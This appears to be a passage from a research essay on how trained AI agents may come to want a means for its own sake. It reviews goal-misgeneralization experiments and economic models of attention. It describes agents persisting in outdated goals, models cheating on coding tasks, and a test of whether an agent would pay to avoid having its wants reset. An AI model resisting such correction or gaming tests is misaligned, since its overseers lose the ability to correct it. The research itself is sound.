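For example, an agent with a bonus of 0.3 knows that the chests are gone and expects to make ten more trips at a cost of 0.1 each. By its current utility, these trips are worth 10 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 2. It would make no trips after the reset, so it should be willing to give up anything less than 2 to avoid it. A stored response to keys gives an agent no reason to give up anything, since the offer is new and involves no key.

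A stale belief can distort the result, because an agent that still believes in the chests expects ten keys to bring 10 × 0.8 = 8. If the observer says that the reset will stop it collecting keys, it may offer up to 8 to prevent the reset, four times as much as the agent whose utility has changed. So the observer should tell it about the chests first, and describe the reset as a change to its wants rather than to its behaviour.

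A refusal to pay is weaker evidence, because an agent may want keys and yet be unable to reason about its own future wants. It may also have the flexible mindset that Bernheim and colleagues describe, and accept new wants that promise more enjoyment. The reset test is most useful for agents that plan well, and these are also the least likely to persist because of simple error.

The tests work better together. An agent is unlikely to be acting only on an outdated habit or belief if it has learned that the keys are useless, makes fewer trips for them when the trips get harder, still collects them after long experience of their uselessness, and gives something up to keep its present wants.

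| Test | Stale action | Stale belief | Changed utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free and salient information | Persists unless the news makes the agent reconsider | Stops after taking in the news and planning again | Persists if the bonus exceeds the cost of a trip |
| Outcome devaluation | Persists | Persists until the new value reaches the store behind the choice | Persists if the agent wants the means itself |
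| Surplus of the means | Collects extra keys at any distance | Collects extras only if it overestimates their use | Collects extras until the trip costs more than the bonus |
| Continued learning without reward | Fades as useless trips accumulate | Stops once the estimate falls far enough | Persists unless learning also changes the want |
| Price of avoiding a reset | Pays nothing | Pays only if it thinks the reset would cost it chests | Pays up to what it expects to gain from more keys |

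## What experiments on trained AI systems show

Langosco and colleagues, who first posted their results in 2021, ran a real version of the maze of keys and chests. They trained small neural networks to play it as an arcade-style game, using only the picture on the screen. Keys helped the networks earn reward during training, but many keys were useless in the test, much as they were for the imagined key collector.

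### Keys that no chest needs

The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. Opening a chest used up one key and was the only source of reward, so agents could use every key they collected. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys had no use. The agents still collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although this brought no extra reward and delayed the reward from the chests. Langosco and colleagues saw this consistently when they repeated the training from different random starting points.

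A stored action explains the behavior better than an outdated belief about the maze, because the screen showed which chests were left. Each agent's network has a critic, which estimates the reward still to come, and an actor, which chooses the moves. The critic guides the actor during training, but afterwards the actor works alone, so no stored value for a key enters the choice. The top right corner of the screen displayed the keys an agent already held, and occasionally an agent spent the rest of the game trying to reach them. An agent that wanted to have keys already had these, but it may have mistaken the display for another key in the maze, so this behavior doesn't rule out that it wanted them.

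In another game, Langosco and colleagues found that an agent's learned actions did not follow its learned value estimates. The player runs right past obstacles to reach a coin, which in training was always against a wall at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end. Across 950 images, the critic, the part of the agent that estimates future reward, gave much higher estimates at the end of the level than elsewhere, whether or not a coin was there. The researchers then let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an agent guided by it would have stopped there. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept running right.

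Someone who used the critic to infer what the agent wanted would have predicted the wrong behaviour. Similarly, finding a number inside a key-collecting agent that rises when the agent is near keys would not show that the number causes the agent to collect them.

Langosco and colleagues also propose a way to distinguish pursuing a goal from repeating memorised moves. They compare how well they can predict an agent's path by assuming that it is pursuing some goal or that it is following an arbitrary rule. In a small grid, this measure gave a 99.99% probability of pursuing a goal to an agent that kept heading for the goal's former location. It gave 6.7% to an agent that had memorised a route and got lost when it started from somewhere else. The measure can rule out the crudest kind of stored action, but the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. The measure would also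 classify an agent with an outdated estimate of what keys are worth as pursuing a goal.

### How many surplus mazes does training need?

Keys were always useful in those training mazes. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* describes an experiment that trained agents on a mix of ordinary mazes (3 keys and 10 chests) and mazes with surplus keys (10 keys and 3 chests). The share of surplus mazes ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and the agents were then tested only on surplus mazes.

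When training mazes were drawn at random from a fixed mix, as is standard, agents put too much effort into collecting keys until about 10% of the mazes had surplus keys. In a simpler game, where an agent may learn to go to a dish instead of the cheese that usually sits on it, the corresponding threshold was about 1%. With the invented figures used earlier, wanting keys as well lowers an agent's average earnings by only 0.007 per maze when 1% of mazes have surplus keys, compared with 0.07 when 10% do, which may be why a small share does little.

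The paper also proves a general version of this point. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and training stops once the agent's average is within 0.01 of the best possible. If surplus mazes make up at most 1% of training, the agent can fail all of them and still meet that standard.

The alternative is to choose the training mazes by regret, which is the best possible score in a maze minus the agent's score. With the earlier numbers, an agent that also has keys as a goal has zero regret in an ordinary maze and a regret of 0.7 in a surplus maze, where it scores 2 instead of 2.7. A second program, called the adversary, finds mazes with high regret and trains the agent on more of them. If the adversary raised the share of surplus mazes from 1% to 50%, the average loss from the extra goal would rise from 0.007 to 0.35, and training would be much more likely to correct it.

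How well this worked depended on how the adversary estimated regret:

| How training chooses mazes | Result with keys and chests |
|---|---|
| At random from a fixed mix | Fails until about 10% of mazes have surplus keys |
| An adversary that edits mazes and can compute the best possible score | Succeeds at every positive share tested, down to 1 in 100,000 |
| The same adversary, but using the best score seen so far in each maze | Does worse than choosing at random |

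The last method fails because an agent rarely gets a high score by chance in a maze with few chests. If the agent has earned 2 on every attempt at a surplus maze, the best score on record is 2, so the adversary estimates the regret at zero when it is really 0.7, and moves on to other mazes. The successful version needs the solution to every maze in advance. A short program can solve a maze, but designers will rarely have anything similar for open-ended work.

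In the main experiments, the successful adversary could not help when the training mix contained no surplus mazes, because its edits could not turn an ordinary maze into a surplus one. In further tests, edits that could create surplus mazes prevented this kind of failure even when the training mix contained none.

Training on surplus mazes reduces the failure without identifying its cause, since it penalises a rule to pick up every key and a want for keys equally. Because the agents had this training from the start, the results are good evidence that a designer can keep the behaviour from forming, but not evidence about whether the same training would remove a want that an agent already had.

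### A useless key on a plain map

Language models raise a different problem because their training text already includes a great deal about keys. Arghal and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B, a language model that OpenAI released in 2025, a complete text map of each small maze. The prompt explained the symbols for keys and doors, and the model chose one move at a time.

When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. With the door gone, it still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, and 97.2% of its moves were the best available. It picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went towards the key. The 75% partly reflects chance, because a model that made mistakes at random would also sometimes move towards the key.

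Another set of mazes had two equally short routes to the goal, with a useless key on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% in identical mazes without a key. With about 100 runs of each kind, that difference could easily be due to chance. The preference for the route with the key is less likely to be due to chance, but the model may have favoured that side of the maze for some other reason.

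This preference may still be very weak. When the routes were equally long, even a tiny bonus for keys could determine which one the agent took. In the choice formula from rational inattention, a split of 67.3% to 32.7% corresponds to a shift of about 0.72 when λ is 1. Either a real liking for keys or a starting belief that keys usually matter could produce that shift.

Arghal and colleagues favour an explanation of the first kind. They suspect that the task in the prompt competes with associations from training, such as the common link in games between keys and progress. These associations could be stored responses or outdated expectations, neither of which requires a value formed during the task. But the model could also have acquired some liking for keys during its original training.

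The same study offers a more direct way to look for mistaken beliefs. The researchers trained a separate program to read the language model's internal activity and reconstruct where the model represented walls, open squares, itself and the goal. In mazes without keys, on average about 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real map were right on the reconstructed one. Many apparent failures to pursue the goal were therefore sensible moves given the model's inaccurate map. The same method could be used on the mazes with a useless key to check whether the model represents a door that isn't there.

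That would still be indirect evidence, because the reconstruction may pick up information that the model doesn't use. Arghal and colleagues found that altering the model's internal activity changed its choices only when they altered every layer of the network at once.

### Profit first, emissions later

Arike and colleagues came closer to the process of intrinsification by having agents spend a long time pursuing a means before returning to the original goal. They put four language models from 2024 in charge of a simulated investment fund, with the overall goal of reducing the emissions of the companies in its portfolio. The agents were first to maximise profit until the fund reached $5 billion, which would give it access to large environmental investments. They were then to ignore profit, buy low-emission stocks and sell high-emission ones.

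The profit phase lasted up to 64 simulated quarters, which produced over 90,000 tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word). The researchers then observed each agent for ten quarters and compared it with an agent that had pursued low emissions from the start. They used two scores, both of which count a negative result as zero:

- The action score is the share of the available budget that the comparison agent put into low-emission stocks, minus the share that the tested agent put into them.
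- The inaction score is the share of the final portfolio that the tested agent still held in high-emission stocks, minus the comparison agent's share.

If the comparison agent puts 80% of its budget into low-emission stocks and the tested agent puts in 60%, the action score is 0.2. An agent that adjusts fully gets 0 on both scores, and the worst possible score is 1.

The models differed widely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an action score of zero in all 240 runs that included a profit phase, and its inaction score rose only slightly in the hardest conditions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Haiku kept its action score close to zero, but its inaction score rose as the profit phase got longer. Inaction scores were consistently higher than action scores across the models.

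A changed utility does not easily explain the result for Claude 3.5 Haiku. If the agent had come to want profit, it would have bought profitable, high-emission stocks as well as keeping its old ones. It bought the right stocks but failed to sell the wrong ones, which looks more like the partial adjustment in a stickiness model. It had to decide what to buy every quarter, but it had to reopen the question of its old holdings itself.

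GPT-4o mini's behaviour has more possible explanations. The prompt warned that nobody would announce the end of the profit phase, so the agents had to look up the fund's size. An agent would keep pursuing profit if it missed the $5 billion mark and so acted on an outdated belief, or if it noticed the mark but lost track of its instructions. In runs where messages from clients and colleagues also pressed for profit, the researchers asked each agent at the end what its goal was. GPT-4o mini usually gave an answer closer to profit than to emissions, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. These answers are the closest the experiment comes to evidence that what the model wanted had changed, but they might only continue the pattern of its earlier messages.

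Arike and colleagues tested that explanation by changing the record of the profit phase. When they replaced it with one long message that repeated a single token, drift fell sharply in almost every case, so the distance between the instructions and the later decisions explains little of the drift. They then kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own replies with meaningless strings. The more of these strings there were, the worse the agents did afterwards, as expected if they were copying their own past behaviour. The worst-affected models tended to be those that had drifted most in the original experiment. However, most of these correlations were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

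They also let models continue from each other's records. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it took over from Claude 3.5 Sonnet than when it continued from its own profit phase. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an action score above zero for the first time when it took over from GPT-4o mini. Most of the individual differences were again not statistically significant. If they are real, the text the agents were given was part of what kept them chasing profit, because each model's network stayed the same throughout.

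Schulz and Scheuber distinguish states that disappear when a model starts a fresh conversation from lasting states, which remain because training has changed the network. The drift in the fund experiment is the kind that disappears. It could still do damage in an agent that works for weeks on a single record, but restarting the agent with its original instructions may be enough to fix it. Arike and colleagues advise against using their test to compare later models, since the best of the four they tested already made almost no mistakes.

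### When models rate means and ends

Some evidence suggests that more capable language models are better at distinguishing means from ends. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues looked at models' stated utilities over simple two-step processes, in which one state leads to another with some probability. They report that these utilities fit a value function more closely as models become more capable, as one would expect if the models rated the first state by what it leads to.

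Suppose an opened chest is worth 1 and having a key leads to one with probability 0.9. An agent that values keys only as a means should rate having a key at 0.9, or at 0.1 if the probability falls to 0.1. An agent with a bonus of 0.3 for keys would give ratings of 1.2 and 0.4. Both agents' ratings fall by 0.8, so sensitivity to consequences doesn't rule out a bonus. The bonus can be detected when keys lead nowhere, because the second agent would still rate having a key at 0.3.

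A good fit to a value function is evidence against a bonus only if the analyst assumes that all reward comes from the final states. An analyst who also allows reward for having a key can treat the bonus as part of that reward and fit both agents perfectly.

A model's stated utilities may also differ from its actions. Human writing often explains that people value money for what it buys, and a model could give similar answers while acting from a stored habit. In the useless-key experiment, the model sometimes fetched the key even though the map it saw had no door.

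### Preferences under further training

Further training can change the network itself, so it tests more directly whether a stored preference can outlast correction. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, gave GPT-OSS-20B two new preferences and examined how later training affected them. They wrote a constitution, a document of five rules for the model to follow. Two of the rules were to prefer six cheeses common in America to six European ones, and to favour America in general.

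The model first learned these rules from documents that described them, then from sample answers that followed them, and finally from rewards for answers that another AI model judged consistent with them. It rarely chose the listed cheeses or picked an American company over a foreign one before this training, but almost always did afterwards.

The researchers then trained the model on tasks that rewarded breaking one of the other rules, such as programming tasks it could pass by cheating. The cheese preference mostly survived, but the preference for America often weakened. This also happened when the later training did not reward breaking any rule, and even when it continued to reward following the constitution.

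Reward alone doesn't explain this difference, because the later tasks had nothing to do with cheese or choosing between companies. A preference can apparently fade as a side effect of training on something else. The other preference's survival doesn't mean it withstood correction, since the later tasks never penalized choosing those cheeses.

One of the three versions of the constitution justified all the other rules, including the one about cheese, as means to America's success. When the researchers asked the model trained on this version to explain its choices, it cited American interests. If the model had preferred the cheeses only for that reason, the preference should have weakened along with its support for America.

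Khursheed and colleagues found that no version of the constitution consistently preserved its preferences better than the others, so the stated justification seems to have made little difference. But their training also rewarded the choice of cheese directly, so the model could have learned the choice and the reason separately, without deriving one from the other. The experiment therefore doesn't show a means becoming an end. It also doesn't show whether the surviving preference was a stored response to questions about cheese or something the model would make an extra effort to satisfy.

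After training that rewarded cheating on programming tasks, models that had learned the constitution's rule against cheating still cheated on similar tasks. On short writing tasks, they cheated only about half as often as a model that had the same programming training but had never learned the constitution. New training may therefore change behaviour in the situations it covers and leave an older rule partly intact elsewhere. Similarly, an agent that learned to ignore keys in one kind of maze might keep collecting them in another.

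All of these results come from one fairly small model, which was trained only once with each version of the constitution, so the differences between versions could be due to chance variation between training runs.

### A devaluation test for language-model agents

None of these experiments combines all the conditions needed to separate a stored action or belief from a changed utility:

| Experiment | Did earlier training make the means useful? | Could the agent tell that it had become useless? |
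|---|---|---|
| Keys and chests | Yes | Yes, from the screen |
| Useless key on a map | Perhaps, through associations in text | Yes, from the map |
| Profit before emissions | No, the prompt assigned the means | Only by checking the fund's size |
| Preferences under further training | No, training rewarded the preferences directly | Nothing made them useless |

The keys-and-chests agents meet both conditions, but they are simple game-players, and nobody can explain to them in words that the extra keys are useless. A language model can take in such an explanation, and it can also learn from rewards for its own actions. Schulz and Scheuber propose an outcome-devaluation experiment that uses both abilities. Their proposal is a design, without results so far:

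1. Start with identical copies of an agent and reward them for particular responses to particular cues. Train one copy briefly and another for much longer.
2. Make an outcome worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase without comment or by telling the agent.
3. Test the agents without feedback.
4. Check whether the agents know which response earns which outcome.
5. Where possible, silence the internal pathway that connects the cue to the response, and test again.

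The design is meant to distinguish excessive habit from weak planning. If the experimenter announces the devaluation in step 2, the agent also receives free information, as in the earlier test, so an outdated belief alone is unlikely to explain persistence.

Language models pose a further complication because their pretraining data may include descriptions of experiments like this one. In text about habits, long practice makes people persist, so a heavily trained agent might persist because it is reproducing that text. Schulz and Scheuber therefore add a "told copy", which is the same model without the reward training but with a written description of the training history. If the copy behaves just like the trained agent, the experiment can't distinguish the effect of the rewards from the effect of the description. If it behaves differently, the agent probably learned something from the rewards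 that the copy did not learn from the description, provided that the copy can use such descriptions in other tasks.

This control is rarely used. Schulz and Scheuber reviewed 43 studies that described machines in psychiatric terms or produced comparable states in them. None of the studies on text-trained models ruled out the possibility that the model was extrapolating from its training text.

Their earlier experiment shows that the other half of the design is practical. They trained sixteen pairs of identical copies of a small language model. The two copies in each pair took the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on what it did. In all sixteen pairs, that copy later learned a new task faster. Reward histories can therefore leave lasting differences between initially identical copies, but the experiment had no told copy and did not test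 whether the agents had come to value anything new.

The devaluation test would need one more step to detect a new want, because its two original explanations, excessive habit and weak planning, both leave the agent's utility unchanged. After telling the agent that the chests are worthless, the experimenter could offer keys in a way that never appeared in training, such as in exchange for points the agent can spend on something else it wants. As with the offer of a reset, a stored response gives the agent no reason to accept. An agent with a bonus of 0.3 for keys should accept if the points it gives up are worth 0.2 to it and refuse if they are worth 0.4. The told copy should receive the same offers, since a model might buy keys because it has read that they are worth having.

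## Results about attention and choice that still hold

Much of the economics of attention still applies to an agent that has come to want keys for their own sake, because the agent still has to decide whether to check for chests before fetching a key, and it will still make mistakes. A result carries over if its proof requires the agent to have some utility function when it chooses, but doesn't require that function to stay the same over time.

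The logit formula for choice under rational inattention meets this condition. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, derive it from the payoffs of the actions in each state, the agent's prior belief, and the unit cost of information, λ. The proof covers a single decision, so the formula holds even if the agent's payoffs were different last month.

Matějka and McKay also show that an analyst can test whether choices fit the formula without knowing the payoffs, as long as the agent sometimes chooses each of at least three actions. The analyst compares the relative chances of choosing two actions across states. If each action's outcome is the same in two states, the relative chances should be the same in both, whatever the other actions bring. The relative chances should also be the same if both actions lead to a mug in one state and both lead to a pen in another.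 When choices satisfy these two conditions, some set of payoffs makes the formula fit. The agent could have started with those payoffs or acquired them later.

### How a bonus changes what the agent looks for

Take the maze in which chests are equally likely to be there or gone, the right choice is worth 1, the wrong choice is worth 0, and λ is 1. Now suppose the agent acquires a bonus, b, for fetching a key. Fetching is worth 1 + b when there are chests and b when there are none. Leaving the key is worth 0 and 1. If "accurate" still means right by the original utility, the formula gives these results:

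| Bonus | Fetches when there are chests | Fetches when there are none | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 73.1% |
| 0.2 | 88.2% | 50.3% | 69.0% |
| 0.3 | 93.8% | 67.3% | 63.3% |
| 0.4 | 98.6% | 90.3% | 54.1% |
| 0.434 or more | 100% | 100% | 50% |

A bonus of 0.2 has a much larger effect than its size suggests, because it also changes what the agent looks for. The agent now loses 1.2 if it wrongly leaves a key, but only 0.8 if it wrongly fetches one. Maćkowiak and colleagues describe a similar case, in which someone reads her bank balance more carefully when it may be negative, because mistakes there lead to high fees. The key collector likewise needs better evidence before it leaves a key, and when it does leave one, it is 80.8% sure that there are no chests, up from 73.1%. In the formula, the total shift towards fetching is 1.01, with 0.2 coming from the bonus itself and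 the rest from the change in attention.

An agent with no bonus that starts out 60.8% confident in the chests would fetch keys exactly as often in each state as the agent with the bonus. Both follow the logit formula, but the agent without the bonus persists because it is optimistic, while the other persists because it likes keys. An economist who assumes fixed utility will attribute the whole shift to belief.

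As the bonus grows, the agent eventually stops looking at all. To find the point where this happens, start with an agent that always fetches and ask whether it would gain by sometimes leaving a key. Maćkowiak and colleagues give the test for an action that an agent never chooses. Here, it compares e^(payoff/λ) for leaving the key with the same expression for fetching it. If the ratio between them, averaged over the two states, is 1 or less, always fetching is best:

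½ × e^(−(1 + b)/λ) + ½ × e^((1 − b)/λ) ≤ 1

The first term covers the state with chests and the second the state without them. Taking out the common factor e^(−b/λ) leaves the average of e^(1/λ) and e^(−1/λ), which mathematicians call cosh(1/λ). The condition becomes e^(−b/λ) × cosh(1/λ) ≤ 1, or

b ≥ λ ln cosh(1/λ)

At λ = 1 this is 0.434. Beyond that point, the agent always fetches, so it appears to follow a fixed rule, but always fetching maximizes its current utility after subtracting the effort of looking.

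Below the threshold, an economist can still work out λ without knowing the bonus. The odds that the agent fetches a key are 7.4 times as high when there are chests as when there are none, both with no bonus and with a bonus of 0.2, because the bonus raises the odds in both states by the same factor. This ratio is e^(2/λ), so λ = 1.

This works only if the agent's utility was constant across all the recorded choices. Suppose half of the records date from before the agent acquired a bonus of 0.5 and half from afterwards, when it fetches every key. In the combined records, it fetches keys 86.6% of the time with chests and 63.4% without. The odds ratio is about 3.7, from which the economist calculates that λ is 1.53. This makes attention seem about 50% harder than it is, because the economist has attributed a change in what the agent wants to difficulty in attending.

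### Cheaper information

The threshold rises as information becomes easier to acquire, from 0.66 at λ = 0.5 to 0.93 at λ = 0.1, and it approaches 1 as λ falls to zero. At λ = 0.1, an agent with a bonus of 0.2 makes the accurate choice more than 99.9% of the time, so its liking for keys has almost no effect on what it does. A bonus below 1 affects choices in this maze only because information takes effort to acquire.

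If the bonus is above 1, fetching a key is better by the agent's current utility whether or not there are chests. Matějka and McKay point out that a rationally inattentive agent never chooses an action that is worse than another in every state. Making information easier to get cannot help, because nothing the agent could learn would make it leave a key.

The dividing line is at 1 because leaving a useless key is worth 1 in this example. In the earlier maze it was at 0.1, the penalty for a useless trip.

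### Stakes in terms of current utility

Doubling the value of a right choice from 1 to 2 raises the threshold to ln cosh(2), or 1.325. When a right choice is worth 1, an agent with a bonus of 0.5 ignores its surroundings and is right only half the time. It starts looking again when the value rises to 2, and is then right 84.9% of the time. The agent wants keys as much as before, so its renewed attention is not evidence that it has stopped wanting them.

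However, raising only one of the payoffs can have the opposite effect. If the agent gets 2 for fetching a key when there are chests, but still gets 1 for leaving a useless key, the threshold falls from 0.434 to 0.355, so an agent with a bonus of 0.4, which was still looking around a little, stops looking. If it gets 1 for fetching useful keys and 2 for leaving useless ones, the threshold rises to 1.355. A developer who tried to make a key collector more careful by increasing the reward for chests could therefore make it less careful. The general result that higher stakes work like a lower λ applies when all the payoffs change together.

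An observer has to measure these payoffs in the agent's current utility, which the observer may not know. Suppose an agent has no bonus but has come to care only half as much about being right as it did in training. When the observer raises the reward from 1 to 2, the agent's own stakes rise from 0.5 to 1. Its accuracy rises from 62.2% to 73.1%, whereas the observer expected it to rise from 73.1% to 88.1%. The observer correctly predicts that accuracy will rise but overestimates the increase. If the agent no longer cared about the reward, its accuracy would not change.

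Researchers reduce this difficulty in experiments on people by choosing the reward carefully. In a study by Dean and Neligh, participants saw 100 red and blue balls and had to judge whether 49 or 51 were red. A correct answer earned between 5 and 95 points, and each point gave a 1% chance of winning a fixed amount of cash. For anyone who maximises expected utility and wants the cash, 40 points are worth eight times as much as 5, however much the cash matters to them. Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2025) reanalyse the results in *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*. Accuracy rose from 67% at 5 points to 71% at 40, 72% at 70 and 75% at 95.

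The same method could work for a learned agent, with chances of winning some prize as the reward. But the observer would first have to establish that the agent currently wants the prize, and it may not want a prize that mattered during training.

A lack of response to better rewards is harder to interpret. In another experiment that Caplin and colleagues reanalyse, people judged the size of an angle, and better rewards often failed to improve their performance. The researchers suggest that participants may have reached the limit of their perception even at low rewards, or that improving further would have taken more effort than the rewards justified. If a learned agent doesn't respond, another possible explanation is that the reward no longer matters to it.

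Researchers who apply these methods to trained systems disagree about whether the analyst knows the utility function. Caplin, Martin and Marx (2025), in *Modeling Machine Learning*, treat it as known because engineers choose the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. *Rationally Inattentive Utility Maximization for Interpretable Deep Image Classification* (2021) gives each trained network a utility function that the analyst doesn't observe. *Rationally Inattentive Inverse Reinforcement Learning Explains YouTube Commenting Behavior* (2019) also starts from choices alone. It checks whether the choices fit rational inattention and, if they do, uses them to estimate utility and the cost of information.

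The loss function is a poor measure of the stakes for an agent suspected of intrinsification, because the agent may now want something that the training objective never rewarded for its own sake. The second approach is safer for such an agent, though it has to infer more from the same choices. For a network that only labels images, the loss function seems a reasonable measure.

### Volatile variables and neglected options

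Agents attend more to variables that change a lot, and this result also holds when stated in terms of current utility. In the earlier pricing example, raising the variance of the state from 1 to 2 increases the manager's average response from half to three quarters of the full adjustment.

Now suppose the manager comes to like high prices for their own sake, and gets a bonus of b for each unit by which she raises her price. Her utility is

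U = −r × (ax − y)² + b × y

where, as before, y is her price, ax is the price that maximises profit, and r is the size of the stakes. Her best price is now ax + b/(2r). With b = 0.5 and r = 1, she charges 0.25 more than she otherwise would in every state. But her attention doesn't change, because the loss from being uncertain about x is the same as before. However large the bonus, she never stops following her costs.

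The key collector stopped looking because it has only two options, and information is useful to it only if it might change which one it takes, whereas the manager can respond to any news with a slightly different price. A new want is therefore more likely to suppress attention when the agent faces a few distinct options than when it can make small adjustments. Volatility matters only for variables that affect what the agent currently wants to do. For example, a key collector with a bonus above 1 will ignore the chests even if they appear and disappear every day.

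Agents also still tend to consider only a few actions when utility can change, and a bonus for one action can make an agent stop considering another altogether. Matějka and McKay prove that making an action more attractive never makes a rationally inattentive agent less likely to choose it. Under fixed utility, an economist would explain an ignored option by strong prior beliefs or information that is hard to acquire. If utility can change, a bonus for another option is a further explanation.

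The sharp threshold depends on how the theory measures the cost of information. In the standard version, the agent knows what its options are and is uncertain only about the state. *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics* (Engh, 2025) adds a cost of finding out which option is which, as when a shopper must work out what each insurance plan covers. In that model, the agent chooses every option it regularly comes across at least some of the time, even one that is worse in all states, because ruling it out completely would take too much effort.

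Suppose the agent encounters the options of fetching the key and leaving it equally often, and the utility penalty per unit of information is half as large for identifying an option as for learning about the state. With λ = 1 and a bonus of 0.5, the standard agent always fetches the key, but under Engh's formula it fetches the key only about 66% of the time. If the agent may have confused its options, an occasional missed key is therefore only weak evidence that it doesn't strongly want the key.

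### Attention that training has fixed

The theory also assumes that agents direct their attention in the best way for their utility. That assumption can fail even if the observer knows exactly what an agent wants. Maćkowiak and colleagues think it probably fails in unfamiliar decisions that must be made quickly. For example, if the car in front bursts a tyre and spins, a driver is unlikely to pick out the most useful information in time.

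Training largely determines what a network attends to. The network's current utility may have little influence on this if the utility has changed since training or the network has stopped learning. The "moment of choice" in the transfer rule includes choosing both what to attend to and what to do, so the rule requires current utility to govern both.

Caplin, Martin and Marx studied what a network learns separately from how well it uses what it has learned. They trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays under three loss functions, with 400 training runs for each. The loss functions differed in how heavily they weighted mistakes on X-rays that showed pneumonia. The network's predictions were close to the best possible given what it had learned. But under all three loss functions, what the network learned was most useful when it was trained with the lowest weight on pneumonia. Under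 the heaviest weighting, the networks trained this way had about 0.4% less loss than those trained with the heaviest weighting.

The gap is tiny but statistically significant, and it rules out the idea that training simply selects the best of a fixed set of things the network could learn. The results are consistent with a model in which the network behaves as if some kinds of learning carried a larger penalty, though this penalty need not match any real use of computing power. The experiment produced the responses to new stakes by training the network again, so it doesn't show that a finished network would change what it notices when its stakes change.

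*Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) found larger differences between two ways of making a network treat a missed case of pneumonia as 99 times as serious as a false alarm. The first method builds this weighting into training, while the second trains without it and adjusts the predictions afterwards. The second method did better on the weighted loss itself, with about 7% less loss for pneumonia and 27% less when the weighted category was cats in a set of everyday images. The effect on final classifications was smaller, and two of the four lung and heart conditions tested showed no average difference.

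Autor and colleagues explain this in much the same way as the maze with a larger reward for chests. If the reward for one answer is large enough, giving that answer is best on almost any evidence, so learning to read the evidence brings little gain. Raising all the stakes could restore a person's incentive to learn. Autor and colleagues argue that this wouldn't work for their networks, because engineers would normally offset larger weights by making each training step smaller. The result about stakes can therefore fail during training as well as after it.

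An agent with fixed attention reacts to a new want differently from one that can redirect its attention. Suppose the key collector learned, under its original utility, to read signs in the maze that are right 73.1% of the time, and can no longer change what it notices. It then acquires a bonus of 0.2, which is too small to make it fetch a key when the signs suggest there are no chests. Its accuracy stays at 73.1%, while the accuracy of the agent that can redirect its attention falls to 69.0%. If the bonus rises above 0.462, the agent with fixed attention abruptly switches to fetching every key.

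Doubling the stakes raises that switching point to 0.924 but cannot make the signs more reliable. With a bonus of 0.2, the agent with fixed attention is still right 73.1% of the time, while the agent that can adjust its attention is right 87.6% of the time. An agent with fixed attention still makes random errors and may still ignore an option. However, its choices no longer follow the smooth logit response, and it does not look harder when more is at stake.

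If raising the stakes brings no improvement, an observer can't tell whether the agent doesn't care or can't look any harder. Telling the agent whether there are chests removes the need to look. Suppose the agent has a bonus of 1.5 for fetching keys and can use what it is told. It will fetch a useless key when leaving it is worth 1, but not when leaving it is worth 2. Higher stakes can then change what the agent does, even if training has permanently fixed what it notices.

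## Results about correction and loss that need new conditions

Economists generally treat an agent that adjusts late as making only limited mistakes. It chooses correctly once it re-evaluates, it welcomes correction because this saves it the effort, and its remaining errors are small because a large one would have been worth fixing. These claims rely on a single utility function both to predict what the agent does and to judge the result. If the agent's utility has changed, each claim can fail, but each still holds under some further condition.

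### An old setting the agent has come to like

Suppose an agent controls the heating in an office, and its training rewarded it for matching the temperature the staff wanted. For a long time that was 20 degrees. The agent now likes 20 degrees for its own sake, although it still cares what the staff want. Let x be the temperature it chooses, θ the temperature the staff want, and x₀ the old setting. A simple invented model of the change is

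original utility = −(x − θ)²

current utility = −(1 − w)(x − θ)² − w(x − x₀)²

The weight w, between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent's current utility depends on staying near the old setting. At w = 0 the two utilities are the same.

When the staff change their minds, a gap d opens between θ and x₀. Working out a new setting costs the agent κ. It decides whether to bother as follows:

1. If it stays at x₀, its current utility is −(1 − w)d².
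2. If it re-evaluates, its best setting is the weighted average (1 − w)θ + wx₀. This is a distance wd from what the staff want and (1 − w)d from the old setting, so its current utility is −w(1 − w)d².
3. The gain from re-evaluating is the difference, (1 − w)²d². This exceeds κ when d is greater than √κ / (1 − w).

An agent with its original utility re-evaluates once the gap exceeds √κ, then closes the whole gap. The attached agent waits longer and closes only a share 1 − w of the gap. This leaves a loss of w²d² as measured by the original utility, no matter how carefully the agent calculates.

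With κ = 1 and w = 0.5, the attached agent re-evaluates only when the gap is above 2 degrees, compared with 1 degree for an agent with the original utility:

| The staff now want | Agent with its original utility | Attached agent | Attached agent's loss by the original utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21.5 degrees (d = 1.5) | Moves to 21.5 | Stays at 20 | 2.25 |
| 23 degrees (d = 3) | Moves to 23 | Moves to 21.5 | 2.25 |

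The loss is the same in both rows, but it occurs in the first because the agent hasn't reconsidered and in the second because it has reconsidered and prefers 21.5.

An economist who saw only when the agent moves could miss the attachment. An agent with its original utility and a re-evaluation cost of 4 would also wait for a gap of 2 degrees, so the economist would estimate the cost at four times its true value. The size of the move distinguishes the two, because the agent with the higher cost would go all the way to 23, while the attached agent stops at 21.5. But the economist also has to rule out poor information, since a rationally inattentive manager adjusts her price only part of the way on average. Inattention no longer explains the partial move if the agent knows exactly what the staff want and still stops at 21.5.

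A slight attachment does little damage in this model. At w = 0.1, the agent re-evaluates at a gap of 1.11 instead of 1, and 1% of the loss at the old setting remains afterward. At w = 0.5, 25% remains, and at w = 0.9, 81% does. The remaining loss rises with the square of w because utility is nearly flat around the best temperature. The familiar claim about small errors therefore holds here as long as w is small and the gap isn't enormous.

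### Does the agent accept correction?

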